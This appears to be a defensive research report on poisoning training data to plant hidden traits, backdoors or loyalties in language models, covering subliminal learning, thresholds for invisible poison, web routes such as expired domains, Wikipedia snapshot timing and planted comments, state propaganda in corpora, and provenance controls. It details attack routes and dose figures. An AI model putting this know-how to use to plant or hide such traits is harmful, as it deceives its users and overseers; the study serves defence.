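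A second explanation is that these tokens teach the student to shift its activations, the numbers that hold a model's intermediate results while it processes text. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction. Such a shift is called a steering vector because adding it to an ordinary model's activations steers the model towards the same behaviour. Fine-tuning on number lists the teacher generated taught the student a very similar shift.

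The team tested whether the vector caused the preference to transfer or was just a by-product. When they removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher was writing, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the corresponding shift in a trained student, more than half of the behaviour disappeared.

In a further test with 16 animals, the vectors that had an effect when added directly mostly belonged to the animals that student models learned to prefer. Four vectors had no effect when added, and none of those four preferences transferred. If the same holds for people, a preference for a world-famous leader should pass to a student model more easily than a preference for General A, about whom the model has learned little.

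The third explanation is more general and comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It builds on a regularity called log-linearity. For a system prompt *s*, a user's prompt *p* and a response *r*, the log-probability that a model gives the response is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ ⟨*ψ*(*p*, *r*), *φ*(*s*)⟩.

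Here *ψ* maps the prompt and response to a vector, and *φ* maps the system prompt to a vector. These vectors have roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. In this picture, the instruction to love owls, *s*, corresponds to the direction *φ*(*s*) minus *φ* of an empty system prompt. Every training item points slightly along or against that direction, whatever its subject. Items written by an owl-loving teacher tend to point along it, and fine-tuning adds up their effects.

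As an invented example, suppose each item from the biased teacher pulls the student towards owls by 0.01 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction. A single item then reveals practically nothing about the bias. The total pull grows in proportion to the number of items, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 items, both are about 100. After 100,000, the pull is 1,000 and the variation about 316. After 250, the pull is only 2.5 and the variation about 16, so on these numbers a few hundred items would not be enough to shift the student reliably towards owls.

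A common way to find out what a dataset teaches is to have a language model judge individual items or small batches. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, point out that this method can miss an effect that comes from thousands of weak correlations, even when every judgement is correct.

### Whether traits can cross between models

These explanations are fairly consistent with each other when the teacher and student share a base model, but they imply different results when the two models are unrelated. This difference matters to any supplier that buys data written by another company's model.

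Blank and colleagues don't expect traits to transfer between unrelated models, because different models represent the same idea in different ways. In their tests, a steering vector usually helped a model predict text written by its own biased version. Steering the open model OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. Steering did help two OLMo models from the same family predict each other's text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer across models than within one.

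Aden-Ali and colleagues expect that traits can transfer between different models, because in their theory the vectors for training items are roughly the same in every model. To test this, they used one model to select a subset of an existing dataset of paired answers for preference training. They removed items directly related to the target behaviour and trained other models on the rest of the subset. A model trained on one such subset began to answer in Spanish, although all the selected text was in English. The effects carried over between model families.

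The bias in that experiment came entirely from the selection of ordinary items, and no biased model wrote the training text. A reviewer who approves of every author, human or machine, would still have to ask who selected the items and how.

The kind of text may explain part of the disagreement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between models when the prompts cover many subjects. Ordinary prose lets a teacher model express more of the associations that many models share than a list of numbers does.

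*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) used benign-looking text to plant targeted social biases in all three model families it tested. Such a bias singles out one group, which makes it closer to a hidden loyalty than a love of owls is. In the religion test, measured bias against the target group rose by 22 to 35 points, while bias against other groups changed by 5 points or less. Accuracy on three standard tests of ability changed by no more than 0.12 percentage points, so routine performance tests would not have revealed the bias.

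### How much data the effect needs

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on this method and on test conditions matching those in training. With the most effective add-on size, training raised the rate at which a Qwen student named the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they changed the system prompt for the test, the rate never exceeded 19.9%. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared.

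An online reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, shows that the last result depended on the settings and data used. Small add-ons could learn the trait from 10,000 number lists. Full fine-tuning needed hundreds of thousands, and the effect was still growing as the data approached 1 million lists. With the larger add-ons, training twice on 25,800 different lists worked better than training 40 times on the same 10,000.

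The reply also shows that testers who only read a model's answers can miss a preference as it develops. In one run, the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand steps. The probability it gave to "cat" was rising the whole time, but the usual settings for generating text exclude improbable words. A tester who could see the model's probabilities would have noticed the preference much earlier.

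Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, attribute the need largely to chance in the teacher's choice of tokens. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and measured how closely the student recovered it. A student that saw only the tokens the teacher had picked still recovered the vector poorly after tens of thousands of examples, but a few hundred were enough for nearly perfect recovery when it saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible token.

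The student model learned only a single vector while the rest of the model stayed fixed, so the exact numbers may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. But companies that train a small model to match a larger one's full output probabilities may pass on a trait with far less data than the experiments on plain text suggest.

Mixing in clean data or making small changes to the text usually weakens the basic effect. Schrodi and colleagues report that paraphrasing the prompts is usually enough to suppress it. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi's team also found that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated it. This evidence suggests that a supplier has some protection if it mixes data from several unrelated teachers. EdgeRunner's training set had less of this variety, since a single model could have written more than a million of its answers. Whether a trait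 would pass from that model to gpt-oss-20b probably depends on how closely the two are related.

### Poison that is both rare and invisible

The best-known experiments on small-scale poisoning used text that looked wrong, such as the random tokens that Souly and colleagues planted. The number lists in the first subliminal learning experiments looked harmless, but they made up the whole training set. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poison in model-written fine-tuning data survived eleven data-level defences and transferred between model families, but that its strength depended on its share of the data rather than the number of poisoned items.

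Two experiments from 2026 show that an attacker can sometimes succeed without either text that a reader could recognise or control over a large part of the dataset. The earlier results alone would suggest that an attacker needs one or the other, which would give a buyer some reassurance.

In the first, Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write number lists for a user called Michael. An unaltered copy of the same model wrote clean lists for other users. A student trained on 5,000 of the German teacher's lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the student answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German but never answered other users in German. From the clean lists, the student learns to associate German with the name rather than the task, as with the archaic bird names described earlier.

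They then kept the 100,000 clean lists and reduced the number of poisoned ones. The table shows how often the student answered Michael in German, averaged over three runs.

| Poisoned lists | Share of the data | Highest rate during training | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 21.3% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.6% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 86.7% | 72.0% |

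The figure of 500 is a rough threshold. In repeated runs with 500 poisoned lists, some students never answered in German, and the result depended on how many examples the student processed before each update to its weights. Training went through the data ten times, so each student processed 5,000 poisoned lists in total, counting repeats. A second model, Gemma-3-4b, needed a few thousand poisoned lists.

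With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data in that test. The largest amount was 400,000 lists, at which poison made up less than 0.4% of the total. Over this range, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the data, as it did for the conspicuous documents in pretraining.

The second experiment is by Shenoy (2026). According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 200 poisoned answers in a fine-tuning set of 20,000, or 1%, planted a triggered political slant. The slant was modest, at 1.45 points on a scale from −5 to +5, but it appeared even after a filter had removed answers with political content.

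The table compares these results with earlier ones. "Visible" means a reader could see the planted behaviour, or something obviously odd, in the poisoned text.

| Experiment | Stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned items | Share | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | pretraining | gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 0.00016% | yes |
| Lamerton and Roger | fine-tuning | loyalty to a politician | about 48,000, counting repeats | 3.1% | yes |
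| Blank and colleagues | fine-tuning | liking for an animal | 10,000 | 100% | no |
| Clarke and colleagues | fine-tuning | German for one user | 500 | 0.5% | no |
| Shenoy | fine-tuning | political slant after a trigger | 200 | 1% | no |

A few hundred items with no visible trace of the planted behaviour can therefore be enough in fine-tuning. Both results depend on favourable conditions. Clarke and colleagues used small models, and their teacher and student came from the same base model. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. The effect weakened when they replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and vanished when they replaced all of them.

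The shares used in both experiments were also thousands of times larger than the share that 250 documents would make up in a pretraining corpus. The nearest pretraining result is in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), a study meant to help data owners prove that a model had trained on their text. Its models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Fewer than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, but in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens that could still mean up to a billion. The altered text might also look abnormal to a reader, even without the secret response in it.

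None of these experiments used harmless-looking text to plant a hidden loyalty. A triggered political slant comes closest because it favours one side without the user's knowledge, but shifting a model's stated opinions is not the same as making it advance someone's interests in unfamiliar situations. There is now evidence that small amounts of invisible poison can instil simple traits during fine-tuning. Applying that evidence to loyalties, or to pretraining at commercial scale, would still be extrapolation.

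A reviewer of fine-tuning data, though, recognises almost no poisoned number lists on sight, so reading ten times as many barely helps. If a ministry thought there was a 10% chance that someone had poisoned such a dataset, its estimate would still be about 10% after its staff had read every item and found nothing.

### Controlling the teacher

Except where somebody biases the selection of the data, this can happen only if somebody compromises the teacher first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the danger as students inheriting malicious traits that a teacher already has, and a teacher without such traits can't pass them on. The supplier therefore has to know the teacher's history, which is harder than choosing a well-known model.

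Compromising a teacher model can be very easy. In most of the experiments, a short instruction in the system prompt was enough, with no change to the model's weights. A data vendor's employee who could edit that prompt for one night could bias everything the model wrote that night. An inspector the next day would find an unaltered model with a good reputation. Records of which model wrote each item would therefore need to include the full prompt used to generate it.

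Prompted teachers may even pass on traits more effectively than fine-tuned ones. In Shenoy's experiment, a teacher whose conservative views came from fine-tuning passed on much less of them than a prompted teacher, although both expressed them about equally strongly.

A teacher can also acquire a trait from its own training data. An attacker could place a few hundred conspicuous documents in the teacher's corpus, and the teacher could then pass the resulting trait to a student through text that looks normal. People reviewing the student's training data would not see the conspicuous documents. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, learned skills and a tendency to cheat on computer tasks can all pass from teacher to student in this way, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. An attack that runs from poisoned web pages through a teacher to a student is plausible, but these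 experiments did not test the whole sequence.

Using several teachers also has a drawback. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers often train one student on the outputs of several specialised models, each covering its own subject. If one of those teachers had an unwanted trait, its subject could act as the trigger, and the contrast with the other teachers' clean outputs would strengthen the backdoor. A military assistant might then be loyal to General A only when discussing logistics, because its logistics teacher had that loyalty. Tests on other subjects would not reveal it. The team suggests removing or standardising features that identify each item's source, such as fixed templates, but has not tested this defence.

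It may be possible to find a teacher's hidden trait without knowing what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that compares several datasets from the same teacher:

1. The investigators collect datasets that the teacher wrote for different tasks, such as coding and general conversation.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how its weights change.
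3. They calculate the average change, *m*, and a matrix *S* that describes how the changes vary between datasets.
4. They calculate *S*⁻¹*m*. This gives little weight to changes that vary a lot, such as skills that only some tasks require, and more weight to changes that every dataset produces.
5. They exaggerate the resulting direction in the model and read what it writes.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered preferences for animals that the investigators had not specified in advance. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers about other subjects. Removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

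The method always produces a direction, whether or not a hidden trait exists, so people still have to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait affects all the datasets in a similar way. A loyalty that the teacher expressed only on one subject, or only for one user, could violate that assumption. If the bias came from a temporary system prompt, fresh data from the same teacher would be clean, so investigators would need the datasets that the student trained on.

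## Evidence from the open web and from deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it through crawling and filtering without knowing which pages a developer will use. Other researchers have estimated how often that would work and looked for signs that somebody has already done it.

### Datasets that change after publication

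In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten image datasets. Each is a list of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs make the pictures themselves hard to distribute. Users download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can change the pictures it supplies.

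In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. The team tested a much smaller attack on their own copy of that dataset, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) and training a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The team also bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

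Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on copies that it publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English edition. They assumed that Wikipedia would not ban the attacker or limit the rate of editing, so the real figure would be far lower. But the English edition has about 7 million articles, so even a thousandth of that 6.5% would be about 450, more than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

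The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture, and the team added a fingerprint check to the most popular download program. The team also suggested that Wikipedia delay releasing each copy until its editors had time to correct it. Wikipedia's staff acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, but about 183 million of its images had changed since its release, across 4.2 million domains, and the team looked closely at only a few thousand of those. They could easily have missed an attack that used a handful of domains.

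### Planted comments and what filters remove

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let strangers post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and replaced real comments in their stored copies with invented questions and answers of about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

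The table applies their measured rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

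About 0.13% of pages would therefore carry a planted comment into the final dataset. The filters removed almost 95% of the pages that still contained planted text after extraction, but mostly for reasons unrelated to that text. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2% compared with 5.5%. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a planted comment usually passes if the article above it does.

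The 0.13% figure applies to one crawl and one set of filters. It may be too high, because the team could not see each site's defences against automated posting. It may be too low for developers who also keep pages in other languages, since the English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated tools. Their estimate assumes that a page with one short comment is as effective as one of the poisoned documents in the 72-model experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment has about 50. To plant the same number of tokens, the attacker would need to get about 8,400 comments into the dataset and would have to try more than 6 million pages. No one has tested whether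 short comments can plant a backdoor as efficiently as long documents.

The attacker could not use advertisements to plant text in Common Crawl, because they load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores the page without running them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which can remove poison. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims that favoured one side. Rewriting therefore gives less protection against the kind of text that might make a model loyal to one side.

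The team then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of new comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rates were 53.6% and 51.3%. The smallest models kept more of the preference when the comments made up a larger share of the tokens.

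Hu and colleagues found the opposite for a backdoor, which survived clean post-training and grew stronger in larger models. This may be because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations weakens a preference that is always active but rarely affects a response tied to an unusual trigger. However, the untriggered preference that Zhang and colleagues planted at a dose of 0.1% did survive.

### State media in the training data

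Governments already get large amounts of political text into training data by publishing it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a particular political leader or institution, the share was as high as 24%.

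Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested the developers' models for memorised text. Given the first half of a phrase typical of state-coordinated media, the models completed it correctly 3% to nearly 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. This suggests the models were trained on such text.

To test what effect the text could have, the team further pretrained Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The team added the articles to a finished model that had seen little Chinese, so the result does not show how many articles it would take to shift a model trained from scratch.

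In commercial models, the team found the pattern it would expect if state media had influenced training. Human raters compared the models' Chinese and English answers to questions about China's leaders or institutions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language when it allowed less press freedom. The team acknowledges that each result could have another explanation, but argues that state influence on training data best explains them together.

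Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but think it has so far been unintentional. If so, the influence is not a hidden loyalty, because nobody set out to change the model. It could still matter to an intelligence service that questions a model in the language of the country it is studying. Reviewers looking for tampering would probably pass these documents, since many are ordinary newspaper articles. Blocking official websites would not remove most of them, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

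*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state and public media supplied only 0.19% of English FineWeb pages in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control accounted for 93% of those state and public media pages, up from 39% in 2013. The latest jump came mainly because independent publishers had blocked crawlers. In languages with little web text, a few outlets can supply much of the data. State and public media accounted for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. A military that needs a model for a less common language may therefore depend heavily on text that a foreign government controls.

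### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites. It republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the suspicion that the articles are meant for machines.

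In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots tested with 15 false stories from the network repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard's statement refers to "retrieved data", the pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. Many people nevertheless took the result as evidence of poisoned training data, and Meduza, which quotes the statement, put that interpretation in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). A developer can block a site from a chatbot's searches at any time, but text that a model has learned in training is much harder to remove.

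*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, describes a similar test from April 2025 with very different results. Its researchers repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The researchers call such gaps data voids and think they explain the citations better than manipulation does. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had labelled the claims as disinformation.

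Thirteen questions are too few to establish how common the problem is. The two explanations can also both be true, as Ridl, a website about Russian politics, points out. Propaganda is most effective where little else is available, and somebody who wants to influence chatbots can look for such gaps or create them. General A would be an easy subject because there is little public information about him. A few dozen flattering articles might make up most of what a search finds about him and most of what a model learns in training.

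More recent tests also point to search as a way for false claims to reach chatbot answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims. Demos warns about false material placed on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will find it when they search. Activists have tried something similar. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI data gained 46,000 followers in about seven months, and that such groups once got a search engine's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

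*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined training data more directly. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Comparing the later figure with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor, about 160 times fewer, is of little use because those documents taught a response to a trigger, while Pravda's articles repeat political claims that often appear elsewhere. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million pages from Russian state media already in English FineWeb, including repeated copies.

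A page in Common Crawl may also never reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentences of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one Doppelgänger site.

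DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archived text does not always reach a model. That is probably right, but the test can't show that Meta excluded those pages, because a model can learn from a document without memorising it word for word. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so DFRLab could not test for them. The evidence therefore shows that Pravda's text is available to developers, but not that it has changed how any model behaves.

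Some developers already try to keep Russian state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes such filtering and notes that Latvia's media regulator has restricted access to domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Blocking known domains can keep out an already identified network, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred pages has no reason to build 150 recognisable websites.

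### A model that consulted one person's views

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report a case that looks more like a hidden loyalty, in which a leading commercial model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A planning assistant that checked one general's views before giving advice would be a serious problem for any headquarters.

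The behaviour alone does not show that anyone poisoned the model. It could have come from an instruction in the system prompt, or from post-training in which the developer rewarded certain answers. The model might also have inferred from public information that this person's opinions mattered to the company that built it, without anyone intending it to act on them. In a separate case that Waight and colleagues mention, xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, which required no poisoned documents.

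To establish poisoning, investigators would need to find the training items responsible and show that a model trained without them behaves differently. They would also need evidence that somebody added the items on purpose and, in the case of a secret loyalty, concealed it.

The case still matters to a military buyer, because a model that gave special weight to one person's opinions reached the public. If an instruction in the system prompt was the cause, even a perfect review of the training data would have missed it. Outsiders noticed the behaviour, but it occurred on ordinary political questions that anyone could ask. They would have been much less likely to find it if it had appeared only when a headquarters lost contact with the capital.

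### Data corruption as a military strategy

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. It notes that the American military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting systems to support military decisions. As commanders rely more on such systems, an enemy has more to gain by corrupting the data behind them.

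That data includes much more than training data. If an enemy feeds false reports of vehicle movements into an intelligence analysis system, the system may recommend the wrong target even though its model is sound. The damage can end once analysts remove the reports, whereas poisoned training data can affect every copy of the model for as long as the model is in use. A review of the training data addresses only the poisoned training data, so a ministry also needs to protect the information its models receive in operation.

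Military lawyers and strategists are discussing both how to poison an adversary's data and how to defend against such attacks. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, considers how the United States might covertly make an adversary's AI less reliable. It also warns that the United States must expect similar attacks on its own surveillance, targeting and logistics models. In one hypothetical example, a model trained on contaminated terrain data misreads the battlefield. *Attacking Big Data*, also from the Lieber Institute, asks whether such an American operation would break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It concludes that the answer depends mainly on the operation's purpose, not on whether the data is public or private.

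These texts show interest in data poisoning as a weapon, but they are not evidence that any state has used it. The aims they describe also differ from General A's. An enemy may only want a model to fail at the right moment, and a fixed response could be enough for that. Experimenters planted one such response, gibberish, with a few hundred documents, though only in models that had not yet gone through post-training. Sabotage may therefore be a more immediate danger than a loyalty that shapes a model's advice.

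### How much a lack of public cases would show

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. A ministry's analysts might likewise find no public report of a planted behaviour in a military model. This should reassure them only to the extent that such a case would be likely to become public.

The public would hear of a poisoning case only if the behaviour appeared and somebody noticed it, investigators established that it was deliberate, and the people who knew made it public. As an invented example, suppose the chances of these three steps are one in two, one in five and one in two. The public would then hear of only 5% of cases. By the formula given earlier for a clean review, a ministry that began with a 10% suspicion and heard of no case should still have a suspicion of about 9.5%.

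Conspicuous behaviour in a popular commercial model is more likely to be noticed, because many people use the model and can compare its answers. A lack of reports is reasonable evidence against a crude slant that appears in everyday use. It is much weaker evidence against poisoning in a version fine-tuned on secret data, which few outsiders can question, or against a backdoor whose trigger has never occurred. A state that had planted a useful backdoor would probably save it for a crisis. A military that discovered one might keep quiet to avoid revealing what it knew to the attacker.

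The absence of reported poisoning would be more informative if suppliers and ministries published their searches, including those that found nothing. Carlini and colleagues published such a search of two image datasets and described what they had checked, so readers can see how much an attacker could still have hidden.

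## What provenance records and data curation can achieve

Reviewers and filters have to recognise poison by its content, which is hard when a poisoned document looks ordinary. Provenance records avoid this problem by showing where each training item came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. Curation, the choice of sources, can also keep out a document that nobody would recognise as poison, provided it comes from a source the developer has excluded.

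Suppose three people each want to get 250 poisoned documents into a supplier's training data. An outsider posts them on public websites and waits for a crawler to collect them. A data contractor mixes them into a delivery the supplier ordered. An insider, an engineer with approved access, adds them directly to the dataset. Each control below works against only some of these people.

### Frozen copies and signed logs

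A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A supplier can keep an unaltered copy of its training data and give the customer the hash of that copy. If the data later produces a different hash, it has changed.

Hashing the training data and storing a copy take little time or money. At about four bytes per token, Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion pretraining tokens would fill 80 terabytes. One processor hashing a gigabyte a second would finish in less than a day, and storing the copy would cost about $19,000 a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month.

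The hash would reveal an insider's changes to the frozen copy unless the insider could also replace the recorded hash, so someone outside the team should keep that record. Hashing would not detect poisoned documents from the outsider or the contractor, because those documents are already in the data when the supplier freezes it.

Hash checks discard more legitimate data when a dataset consists of links. Checking pictures against their original hashes would block the expired-domain attack described earlier, but it would also reject every picture that had changed for an innocent reason. A strict check would have removed about 45% of LAION-400M.

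A log records every item and the point in training at which the model processed it. To make the log append-only, software puts the hash of the previous entry into each new one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function and *e*ᵢ is the new entry. Anyone who alters an old entry changes every later hash, so a customer who has kept the latest hash can detect a rewritten log. A digital signature ties each entry to the account that made it. For 20 billion documents, hashes of 32 bytes each would take up only 640 gigabytes.

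The log would not block any of the three attackers. It would leave evidence against the contractor and the insider, which might deter them, but it would record only a web address and a date for the outsider. The insider may also be able to avoid the log, because it contains only what the training software sends to it. Someone who controls that software could train the model on 250 extra documents without logging them.

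### Approval by a second person

Many software companies require a second engineer to approve any change to important code. The same rule for training data would make it hard for an insider to add 250 documents alone. Developers have little reason to change a dataset after they finish filtering it, so even a small late edit would need an explanation.

The insider could instead hide the documents in a large, legitimate change. Suppose a contractor delivers 1.6 million fine-tuning records, as many as EdgeRunner used, and the insider adds 250 more before asking a colleague to approve the import. If the colleague reads 100 records at random, the chance of seeing a poisoned one is less than 2%. Comparing the file's hash with one that the contractor computed before sending it would be much more effective, because the hashes would differ even if the extra records looked innocent. This check would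 miss poisoned records that the contractor had added before computing the hash, since the hashes would then match.

The rule also has to cover the code that filters and orders the data, and the list of approved sources. Otherwise an insider could let the documents in by changing a filter. The main drawback is delay. Two colluding employees can defeat the rule, as can someone who steals two engineers' credentials.

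### Choosing trusted sources

An allow-list admits text only from named sources. The best evidence of how much text this leaves comes from research on copyright. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. Filtering left about 460 billion tokens, or 2.3% of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

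To compare the quality of different datasets, they trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each.

| Training data | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| FineWeb (filtered web pages) | 43.7 |
| Common Pile | 40.8 |
| Common Corpus (open text in many languages) | 37.6 |
| KL3M (almost entirely government documents) | 36.2 |

The Common Pile model matched the FineWeb model on science questions but did worse on everyday common sense, probably because Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies.

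Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Comma, on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on a different set of tests, slightly above five conventional models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The more recent Qwen3 8B scored 71.3, but it had trained on 36 times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the choice of sources. But a developer restricted to open sources could not easily close the gap, because Kandpal and colleagues already had to use many sources six times to reach a trillion tokens. Training on the whole mixture twice raised the average to 57.4.

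Restricted collections can still produce useful small models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on Common Pile text. The model beat the other open models of its size, though the larger Comma and the conventionally trained models in the comparison did better. Other languages have less text to choose from. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

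A developer could also exclude only part of the web. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that leaving out sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away made little difference to performance, at least for models that a university could afford to train. This suggests that developers can drop some sites without losing much performance, but the study did not select sites by whether strangers could post on them.

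Selecting text by licence, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would not prevent an outsider from contributing text. Forum posts, wikis, GitHub discussions and chat logs made up about 30% of Comma's training mixture, or 300 billion tokens, and most of this text is written by members of the public. The openly licensed news sites include Tasnim, an Iranian news agency. Removing everything that strangers can edit would leave a collection closer to KL3M, which had the lowest score in the table.

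Each poisoned document in a small collection also has more effect, because developers repeat the data during training. Comma's developers trained the model on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange six times per trillion tokens. If a repeat has the same effect as a new document, 42 poisoned posts would give the model about 250 exposures.

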